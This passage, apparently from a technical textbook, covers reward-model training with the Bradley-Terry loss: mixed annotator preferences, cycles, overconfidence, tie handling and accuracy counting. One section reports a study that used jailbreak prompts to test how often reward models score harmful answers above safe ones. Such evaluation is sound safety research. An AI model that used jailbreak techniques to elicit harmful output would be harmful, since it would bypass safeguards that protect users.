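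Reward models get around this by computing the score from features of the text. Springall used a version of this idea in 1973, modelling each competitor's strength as a weighted sum of its characteristics. A scalar head does the same with the features in the network's hidden state. Comparisons involving one response can then affect the score of another it was never compared with, because both are polite, say, or both contain a calculation error. A reward model therefore depends on the network's features capturing what annotators care about, as well as on the Bradley-Terry formula.

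Sun and colleagues prove that this can work in principle. They assume that true utility is a smooth function of a fixed set of features and that the training pairs rarely have very lopsided preferences. As the number of pairs grows, a neural network that comes close enough to the minimum loss recovers the true utilities up to an additive constant. The proof allows the two responses in a pair to answer different prompts. If the responses in each training pair always share a prompt, the guarantee covers only utility differences between responses to the same prompt, because it averages over pairs like those in the data.

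The theorem doesn't help much in deciding how many pairs to collect, because its error bound shrinks extremely slowly when there are many features. With 2,048 features and a moderately smooth utility function (smoothness 2 in the theorem's terms), halving the main term would take about 2<sup>513</sup> times as many pairs. Reward models learn from far fewer, probably because only a few feature combinations matter for most judgements.

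Score gaps are hard to estimate when one response almost always wins. The error in the score gap is roughly the error in the predicted probability *p* divided by *p*(1 − *p*), which multiplies the error by 4 at 50% and by about 100 at 99%. Pairs of similar quality therefore give the most precise estimates of the gap, even though annotators make more mistakes on them.

### When annotators want different things

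Annotators may disagree because they value different things, as well as through random error around a shared utility. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each annotator is consistent. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

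| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

The model scores B above A although 60% of annotators prefer A. No set of scores can fit all three percentages. Annotators prefer A to B and to C by the same margin, so under the formula, B and C would need equal scores, yet every annotator prefers B to C. The best fit raises B's score because B always beats C.

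This compromise lowers accuracy. The fitted order B, A, C agrees with 40% of the labels on the first pair, 60% on the second and 100% on the third, or 66.7% overall. The order A, B, C agrees with 73.3%. If A and B both scored about 1.39, with A slightly higher, the model would reach 73.3% accuracy with a loss of 0.565, compared with 0.560 for the fitted scores. Training that minimized the loss perfectly would therefore produce the fitted scores, which are 6.7 points less accurate.

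The rule behind this result comes from setting the gradient to zero. For each response *i*, the minimum satisfies

$$\sum_{j \neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

where *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of annotators who prefer *i* to *j*. The predicted wins have to match the actual wins in total, but not pair by pair. In the table, A's predictions of 42% and 78% add up to the same 120% as its two actual shares of 60%. B has 140% and C has 40%, so B comes first.

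Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds in general. With unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a small penalty on large scores, the fitted scores rank responses by their average share of wins, which is the same ranking that a voting rule called the Borda count gives. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

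This result depends on each kind of pair being equally common. If the dataset had more than twice as many A–B pairs as pairs of each other kind, A would get the highest score. The same people with the same opinions can therefore produce a different ranking if the developer samples the pairs in different proportions.

Whether B or A *should* come first is debatable. A is the majority's favourite, but 40% of annotators rank it last, while B is everyone's first or second choice. A developer who wants a broadly acceptable chatbot might prefer B. Held-out accuracy can't show which should come first, because it measures agreement with individual labels and so favours the majority's choice on each pair.

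The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the few low-income users benefit greatly from the information. Mentioning the grants has the higher average benefit, but most comparisons favour leaving them out, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention them. Regression on ratings would preserve the average if people could report how much each answer helped them, but it would also give a small group with extreme views more influence.

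If the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the fitted order matches the order of average utility under mild conditions. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Pairwise comparisons can hide groups of annotators with opposing preferences. If half of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone answered at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise data cannot identify the different types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Recording an anonymous annotator ID with each label would be a simple precaution, since it lets the developer check for such groups later.

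Annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as in any vote. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 140% to 80% and A would come first. Paid annotators usually have little reason to do this, but users giving feedback on a product they rely on might have more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed objectives on Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. Some of its labels show which response was more helpful and others show which was less harmful, but an ordinary reward model is trained without any indication of which kind each label is. They trained models on each kind of label separately and on both together. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, to measure how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

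| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label was only 4.4 points less accurate than the specialist on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, a failure that helpfulness accuracy alone does not reveal.

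The last row comes from a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response and then uses a value near the bottom of that range. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so this value is low. Using the low value was essential, because the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when the researchers used its average score. The method can also warn that labels mix different criteria. In one version, the text could explain 0.89 of the score variation for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the mixture.

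### Preferences that go in circles

A single score per response can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, an annotator might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is much shorter.

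If annotators prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, all equally strongly, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives the three responses the same score, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in each pair. Any strict ranking gets at most two of the three pairs right. A model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner directly could get all three right, but it would no longer provide one score per response.

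Pooled preferences can also form a cycle when no individual's preferences do. If a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Most preference datasets can't show whether cycles are common. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with two per prompt can't contain one. If annotators rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, no single person's ranking can contain a cycle, so cycles can only appear when several people rank the same set. To check for cycles, developers need to collect a separate judgement on each pair from a set of three responses, for at least some prompts.

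Even without a cycle, the formula strongly limits how preferences combine. The odds multiply, so if 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, 88% should prefer A to C. In the earlier example with two groups, 60% prefer A to B and everyone prefers B to C, so the formula would require everyone to prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that does not rely on a score for each response. It treats training as a game between two policies and aims for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. Such a policy can exist even when preferences are cyclic, because it can mix several kinds of response.

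### Labels that never vary

If every annotator prefers A to B, raising A's score relative to B's always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so no finite score gap minimizes it.

Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but training labels often make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer A, the correct score gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. But with only one label for the pair, the dataset records that either A or B won 100% of the time. Even with three annotators, all three would choose A in 51% of cases. A network that can memorise individual pairs can therefore lower its training loss by pushing their scores far apart, whatever the true preference is.

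This growth slows quickly. If training moved the score difference directly in steps proportional to the gradient, getting from 0 to 10 would take about 150 times as many steps as getting from 0 to 5. Stopping training early therefore limits the difference effectively, as does a penalty on large scores. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and proposes a loss whose minimum is at a finite score difference. This loss should stop the model's confidence from growing without limit, but a policy can still exploit a response that the model ranks too high by a modest amount.

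In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues describe RLHF as relying on two approximations. The first is that a score for each response can replace preferences between pairs, and the second is that the reward model generalises to the policy's new responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so it avoids the second approximation but still depends on the first. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which restates their argument, near-certain preferences make DPO overfit the data and make the penalty that should keep the policy close to its starting point ineffective.

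The same mechanism can weaken that penalty when there is a separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the policy that best balances the score against the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is the starting model's probability of writing response *y*, *r*(*y*) is the response's score, and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and τ is 1. With the correct gap of 1.39, the best policy chooses A over B 80% of the time. With a gap of 10, it chooses A more than 99.99% of the time, so the penalty has almost no effect.

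### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses in the same order as their true utilities, a property they call order consistency. Its purpose is to identify good responses, so it doesn't need to predict preference probabilities. Any transformation of its scores that preserves their order is harmless for this purpose, even one that makes the model very overconfident.

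This argument assumes much less about annotators. They only have to be at least 50% likely to choose correctly on any pair, and more likely as the gap in utility grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both special cases. Under these assumptions, the better response is always the more likely choice, so a model that agrees with the labels as often as possible should also learn the right order.

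One version of their theorem guarantees that the model orders at least 75% of pairs correctly if it matches 99.75% of the labels and the annotators are right about 97% of the time on practically every pair. The helpfulness specialist in the previous experiment matched 72.6% of the labels. Order consistency is still a sensible goal, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a typical reward model.

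The argument also assumes that a true order exists. When annotators belong to different groups, maximising accuracy gives the order A, B, C in the earlier example, while the Bradley-Terry loss gives B, A, C. We can't call either order wrong until we decide whose preferences count and how much.

If a reward model only needs to rank responses, an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues split up the pairs, label each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, and train the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and one response. The score is the logit, the logarithm of the predicted odds that the response was chosen. This works with any standard classifier, including decision trees, and the code doesn't have to process two responses together.

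The classifier estimates how often a response beats a typical competitor, the same share of wins that determines the Borda count. In the example with two groups, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%, which gives logits of 0.41, 0.85 and −1.39. The order is still B, A, C, so switching to a classifier doesn't solve the problem of mixed preferences.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. They used six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, helpfulness and harmlessness prompts from Anthropic, and small reward models trained on fixed text features. An existing reward model simulated the annotators' choices, with random errors that were more frequent on close pairs. They then used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 responses and the existing one to measure how much the picks improved.

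Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models. They did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs when noise was fixed at a moderate level, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human preference labels are often noisier than that, so the classifier is worth trying.

The experiment gives little evidence about what happens when the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail, because the simulated annotators satisfied them. An existing reward model gave each response one fixed score, and the chance of a correct label was the sigmoid of a constant times the score gap. The annotators had no cyclic preferences and weren't split into groups with different values. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from something else, such as how well each method learns from limited, noisy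 data. That advantage may not carry over to developers who train a whole language model.

The researchers also compared responses to different prompts, which improved the reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. They argue that cross-prompt pairs have larger gaps in utility, so annotators make fewer mistakes. Cross-prompt labels could also fix the constant for each prompt, which same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. But the annotator was simulated by a model, which could compare a tax answer with a poem by comparing their scores. If that model was trained only on same-prompt pairs, the difference between those scores was partly arbitrary. The researchers then used the same model to evaluate the results, which may have made cross-prompt labels look better than they are. Human annotators would first need instructions on what it means to compare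 responses to different prompts.

### Where the size of the scores matters

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when no two responses have the same score, the chance of selecting a response depends only on the original policy and the response's rank. If the policy rarely writes a response, best-of-N multiplies its probability by about *N* × *F*<sup>N−1</sup>, where *F* is the share of the policy's responses that score lower. With *N* = 16, such a response becomes about 3.3 times as likely if it is at the 90th percentile, and is almost never selected if it is at the median.

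The order must be right among the highest-scoring answers, though, because the selected answer comes from among them when *N* is large. Schweisthal and colleagues scored answers to school-level mathematics problems with an existing reward model. As *N* increased, the average score of the selected answers kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. A reward model can order most pairs correctly and still have this problem if its mistakes are concentrated among its highest scores.

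When the developer trains the policy with a penalty, the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write three responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and τ is 1. The best policy then gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Doubling the scores preserves the order but changes the probabilities to 2%, 12% and 87%, as halving the penalty would. The spread of the scores can also affect how quickly the policy improves during training.

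Averages depend on the gaps as well, even when the Bradley-Terry formula fits perfectly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three responses that score 0, ln 9 and ln 2. An unrestricted policy does best by always writing the second response, which has the highest score and is preferred to each of the others. But suppose the choice is between a policy that writes the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, and a policy that always writes the third. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, yet people would prefer the third response in 50.5% of comparisons. Maximising the average score therefore doesn't necessarily maximise how often people prefer the policy's answers.

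## What to do with pairs the annotators called equal

Annotators often call two responses equal, but the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so anyone training a reward model with it has to decide what to do with these pairs.

Ties can be common. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that 29.4% of the human votes in a public dataset from the chatbot-ranking site Chatbot Arena were ties. GPT-4 gave both responses the same rating in 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset.

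### How a tie becomes a false preference

Many developers train on a version of UltraFeedback that lists one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. One prompt is a question about what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses describe her as a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet in London. GPT-4 rated both 8.5, but the dataset lists the one that adds "Confidence: 95%" as chosen. Guo and colleagues found equal ratings in 12.1% of the pairs in this version.

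When the reward model gives two responses equal scores, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.5, so training on a tied pair still raises the score of the response labeled the winner. One such pair does little harm, but the effect of many depends on how the dataset's builders picked the winners. If they picked at random, the effects mostly cancel out. If their code always picked the longer response, the effects add up, and the reward model learns to prefer length.

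Forcing annotators to choose can cause the same problem. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) argue in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that irrelevant features are especially likely to sway people when they choose between two nearly equal options. An annotator who sees no difference in quality may pick the response with the neater formatting.

### Discarding ties

The simplest solution is to drop tied pairs before training, as an example in TRL's documentation does. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang et al., 2024) reports that Meta also discarded pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3 with DPO.

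Discarding ties requires no change to the loss and keeps careless ties out of training. But it also discards information the developer has paid for. For example, a tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence that the extra length didn't matter to the annotator, and a dataset of only clear preferences may never show this.

### Soft labels and random winners

A developer can keep the ties by giving each response half a win. This is a soft label of one half, and the loss on a tied pair becomes

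$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(\Delta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

A tied pair has no chosen response, so Δ is the first response's score minus the second's. With a soft label of one half, swapping the responses doesn't change the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − ½, which is zero only at Δ = 0, where the loss has its minimum of ln 2 (0.693). At Δ = 2 the loss is 1.127 and the derivative is 0.381, so gradient descent pulls the two scores together. OpenAI used this label for ties when training the reward model for WebGPT, its 2021 system for answering questions using web searches.

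In the earlier training code, the change takes two lines. Here `tied` is true for tied pairs, and `logsigmoid` is the same PyTorch function as before:

```python
target = torch.where(tied, 0.5, 1.0)
loss = -(target * logsigmoid(delta) + (1 - target) * logsigmoid(-delta)).mean()
```

Picking a random winner for each tied pair gives the same expected loss as a soft label of 0.5, because the loss is −log σ(Δ) half the time and −log σ(−Δ) the other half, where Δ is the difference between the two rewards. However, random winners add noise. At Δ = 0, the soft label gives a gradient of zero, while a random winner gives a gradient of ±0.5. A large network can also memorise the random winners if the developer keeps the same ones over several epochs.

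A third way is to add each tied pair to the dataset twice, once with each response as the winner. The two losses add up to twice the soft-label loss, so each tie counts as two pairs. This is convenient with a library that accepts only chosen and rejected responses.

With soft labels, the loss on a tied pair can't go below 0.693. If 20% of the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.139 even if the model predicts every other label perfectly. Logging the loss separately for ties and clear preferences makes the training curve easier to interpret.

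### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

Soft labels teach the model to give tied responses similar scores, but the model still can't predict how often annotators will declare a tie. Two extensions of Bradley-Terry add this ability.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. They assumed that a judge who perceives only a small difference between two items calls them equal. With α for the threshold, and Δ for A's score minus B's, the probabilities are

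$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$$

For pairs with a clear preference, this model gives the margin loss with margin α. When α is zero, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Roger Davidson took a different approach in 1970. He started from Luce's choice axiom, which in this setting requires the odds of A winning rather than B to equal the ratio of their strengths. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With ν controlling how common ties are, this gives

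$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}$$

The table uses a Rao-Kupper threshold of 0.5 and a ν of 0.324, so that both models predict the same share of ties between equally good responses.

| Δ | Rao-Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
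| 0 | 37.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% | 37.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 81.8% | 10.7% | 7.6% | 72.8% | 17.4% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 90.4% | 7.9% | 1.7% |

Ties become rarer in both models as the gap grows, but more slowly in Davidson's. With this threshold, a tie is never the most likely outcome under Rao-Kupper, even when the scores are equal. A tie can be the most likely outcome only if the threshold is above ln 2, or about 0.69.

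The choice axiom matters when a developer discards ties. At Δ = 2, A's strength is *e*², or 7.4, times B's. Under Davidson's model A also wins 7.4 times as often as B, so the remaining pairs follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Under Rao-Kupper A wins 10.8 times as often, which violates the axiom and makes the gap look larger than it is. Splitting the ties evenly, with soft labels or random winners, makes the gap look smaller under both models. If the true gap is 2, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited data on that pair gives:

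| How annotators behave | Ties discarded | Ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 2.38 | 1.91 |
| Davidson | 2.00 | 1.48 |

In all four cases, a larger true gap produces a larger fitted gap. The treatment of ties therefore shouldn't by itself change which response in a pair scores higher, so it matters less for best-of-N sampling than for uses that depend on the size of the scores.

The tie-aware losses also train the model much as soft labels do. At Δ = 2, the Rao-Kupper loss on a tie has a gradient of 0.74, close to the 0.76 from adding the pair in both orders. The Davidson loss has a gradient of 0.31, compared with 0.38 for one soft label. Developers who only need scores can probably get most of the benefit from soft labels. The extra parameter in the tie-aware losses is more useful if they also want to predict ties.

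Both models may predict ties poorly with only one parameter. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both to Chatbot Arena votes and found errors above 10% on tied outcomes. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots cut the error on ties by a factor of about 100 and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

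That solution doesn't transfer directly to reward models, because one comparison per response is too little data to estimate separate tie parameters. A reward model would have to predict the threshold from the text. Still, the result suggests that one threshold may not suit both a question about the height of Mount Everest, where many answers are equally good, and a request for a short story. Ameli and colleagues measured how well the models fitted votes, so their result doesn't show that a single threshold makes a reward model rank responses badly.

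### Experiments with tie-aware losses

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived how much learned score differences shrink when annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model and the dataset gives ties random winners. With a threshold of 0.5, the shrinkage never exceeds 0.12 points. With a threshold of ln 5 (about 1.6), where equally good responses tie two-thirds of the time, it can reach 0.96 points. In a simulation with known true scores, a network trained with the Rao-Kupper loss estimated score differences more accurately than one trained with Bradley-Terry, and its advantage grew as ties became more common.

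Their test on language models is harder to interpret because they had no human-labelled ties, which they acknowledge as the main limitation. They instead used two language models, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b, to judge whether the responses in each pair from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as equal (about 0.5%) and Qwen 3,553 (about 2%), both far below the share of ties in human arena votes.

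Liu and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with and without the Rao-Kupper loss. The tie-aware version won more often as the share of ties in the training data grew, and most often when every pair was a tie. This may be mostly because ordinary DPO made the model worse by training on arbitrary winners, rather than because the tie-aware version learned from ties. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. All these scores are zero at the start of training, which already minimises the Rao-Kupper loss on every tie, so a policy trained with that loss only on ties should barely change.

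Chen and colleagues tested ties in translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. They paired the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese-to-English. For ordinary DPO, they labelled the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score as the winner of each tie.

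Adding these ties to ordinary DPO made the policies worse on both tasks. With the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss, the policies stayed closer to the starting model than those trained without ties and performed about as well, with no clear gain in the best quality they reached.

The effect on scores was much larger. On held-out ties, where the translations were almost equally good, the DPO model trained only on clear preferences gave score differences with a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 with the Rao-Kupper loss. A model trained only on clear preferences can therefore make very confident predictions about pairs on which people would see no difference.

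Guo and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper loss with DPO as well, but they had human ties from Chatbot Arena. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs for Mistral-7B, with a threshold of 0.1:

| Training data | Ordinary DPO | Rao-Kupper DPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

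Training on ties helped the Rao-Kupper version on the arena data but not on UltraFeedback. With a threshold of 0.5, the arena gain shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3. The UltraFeedback test had 1,500 pairs, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. The tie-aware loss also did better on UltraFeedback when the training data contained no ties, which suggests that some of its advantage comes from the margin it applies to clear preferences.

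### Ties that weaken irrelevant features

Another reason to keep ties is that they can teach a model what to ignore. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies spurious features, which correlate with the training labels but don't affect the quality of a response. For example, longer answers might usually be better in the training data because they contain more correct information, even though length itself adds nothing.

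One analysis of DPO covers a simple case where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, so the loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for a scalar head on a frozen network. In this case, the trained model generally gives spurious features some weight if chosen responses have more of them on average or if they correlate with features that matter. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this weight, even when every label is correct.

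Training on ties can reduce a reward model's bias towards longer answers. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is 100 words longer, and the reward head adds 0.02 points per word. The longer answer scores 2 points higher, and a soft label of 0.5 pulls that difference towards zero. Since the answers differ only in length, training can close the gap only by reducing the weight on length. The features that determine quality are the same in both answers, so this tie doesn't directly affect their weights.

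Moya and colleagues also derived how much the weight shrinks when score differences are small and the spurious features vary equally and independently. If *q* is the share of ties in the training data, and *v* is the variance of the spurious differences in ties divided by their variance in clear preferences, then

$$\frac{\text{spurious weight with ties}}{\text{spurious weight without ties}} \leq \frac{1-q}{1-q+qv}$$

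If 25% of the pairs are ties, dropping them leaves at most 75% of the weight when the variance is the same in both kinds of pair, and at most 37.5% when it is five times as large in the ties. Ties between responses that look very different are therefore the most useful.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on a hotel-recommendation task, with and without extra ties whose winners were chosen at random. Price, distance and rating were among the features that determined which hotel was better. Lobby size, building age and number of employees were irrelevant but almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers then changed this correlation in the test data. Thornley and colleagues describe the same experiment and add a version in which the tied hotels differed less in the irrelevant features.

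| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differed less | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differed strongly | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a test set with the same correlation as the training data would not have shown the improvement. The improvement probably didn't come from the extra training data alone, since the two sets of ties were the same size and gave different results. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the researchers increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 clear preferences. When ties made up a quarter of the data, it rose to about 70%.

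These results are promising, but they come from synthetic data and small models. The method hasn't yet been tested for reducing a preference for length or flattery in real preference data. It also depends on balanced labels, because always choosing the same kind of response as the winner would strengthen the bias. Even balanced ties only counteract the bias in the clear preferences without removing it, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes selecting the ties that most reduce reliance on spurious features when a developer can't train on all of them.

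A more basic limit is that annotators have to recognise a tie. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader noted that annotators can judge only whether two responses look equally good to them after careful inspection. The person who replied agreed that ties can't correct mistakes that annotators miss, but argued that ties can still make a model rely less on superficial appeal. For example, if annotators miss the same error in two proofs of a theorem, labelling the proofs equal won't help the reward model find the error.

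### Choosing a treatment

How to handle a tie depends on why the annotator declared it. If the responses are equally good, the developer should keep the pair with a soft label of one half. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses add a parameter, which is worthwhile only if the developer needs to predict ties. None of the language-model experiments above involved training a separate reward model, so it makes sense to train one with the ties and one without, then compare their accuracy on held-out pairs with a clear preference. A second test set in which the longer response is often the worse one would show whether including ties also reduced the model's bias toward longer responses.

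A soft label can be harmful if the annotator called the pair equal because they were unsure. Someone who can't follow two proofs in quantum mechanics may call them equal when one is wrong, and a soft label would teach the reward model to give the correct and incorrect proofs the same score. The developer should ask an expert to label the pair, or discard it if an expert costs too much.

The developer should also discard ties from careless annotators and check those annotators' other labels. Signs of carelessness include calling far more pairs equal than colleagues do on similar prompts and answering faster than anyone could read the responses.

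The easiest way to separate pairs that are equally good from pairs the annotators couldn't judge is to give annotators different buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell". For an existing dataset, the developer can ask careful annotators to relabel a sample of the ties. If they mostly call the pairs equal or split evenly between the two responses, soft labels are reasonable. If they consistently agree on a winner, the original ties were probably mistakes. When relabelling isn't possible, discarding the ties is the safer default. It loses some information, but it doesn't teach the model that a good response and a bad one are equal.

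## Counting correct pairs and equal scores

Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Sometimes the model gives both responses the same score, and researchers and software libraries don't all count these pairs the same way. The counting rule alone can change a reported accuracy by several percentage points.

### Computing strict accuracy

Strict accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. For *n* held-out pairs,

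$$\text{strict accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[r_{\text{chosen},i} > r_{\text{rejected},i}\right]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A tied score makes the statement false, so it counts as an error.

To measure accuracy, the developer switches off dropout, formats the held-out conversations exactly as in training, and scores each response once. The code then counts the pairs in which the preferred response scores higher and divides by the total number of pairs, including ties.

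With the `score` function from the training code, and `chosen` and `rejected` now holding held-out conversations, this takes a few lines:

```python
backbone.eval(); head.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    r_chosen, r_rejected = score(chosen), score(rejected)

assert torch.isfinite(r_chosen).all() and torch.isfinite(r_rejected).all()
n = len(r_chosen)
wins = (r_chosen > r_rejected).sum().item()
ties = (r_chosen == r_rejected).sum().item()
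strict = wins / n
half_credit = (wins + 0.5 * ties) / n
```

A large held-out set has to go through the network in batches. The code should collect the scores from every batch before counting the correct pairs, because averaging the batch accuracies gives too much weight to a small final batch. For example, 1,000 pairs in batches of 64 make fifteen full batches and one of 40. If the model gets 70% of the pairs right in the full batches and 50% in the last one, its accuracy is 69.2%, but the average over batches is 68.8%.

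### Four rules for tied scores

Suppose a reward model orders 700 of 1,000 pairs correctly and 260 wrongly, and gives both responses the same score in the other 40. The table shows its accuracy under four rules, where *W*, *L* and *T* are the numbers of wins, losses and ties. The last column shows the same for a model that gives every response the same score.

| Treatment of tied scores | Formula | 700 right, 260 wrong, 40 tied | Every score equal |
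|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors (strict) | *W* / *n* | 70.0% | 0% |
| Count as half right (half credit) | (*W* + *T*/2) / *n* | 72.0% | 50% |
| Drop from the count | *W* / (*W* + *L*) | 72.9% | Undefined |
| Count as right | (*W* + *T*) / *n* | 74.0% | 100% |

Counting ties as correct gives the useless model a perfect score. It is easy to do this by accident, either by writing `>=` instead of `>` or by using NumPy's `argmax`, which returns the position of the largest value. If two values are equal, `argmax` returns the position of the first, and the chosen response usually comes first.

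Dropping ties can raise a model's accuracy when it fails to separate difficult pairs. Suppose a model gets 80% of 500 easy pairs right and 60% of 500 close pairs, with no ties, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The developer then loses useful information by rounding the scores so coarsely that every close pair becomes a tie. Accuracy still rises to 80% if the developer drops the ties and to 90% if they count as right. Half-credit accuracy falls to 65% and strict accuracy to 40%.

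### Where tied scores come from

A scalar head can produce so many different values that exact ties should be rare. When they are common, the cause is usually in the data, the code or the number format.

Some pairs contain two identical responses. A policy can generate the same text twice, particularly when the correct answer is short, and truncation can make two responses identical if they differ only beyond the cut-off. No reward model can rank such a pair correctly, so the developer should compare the token sequences and remove identical pairs from the held-out set before testing.

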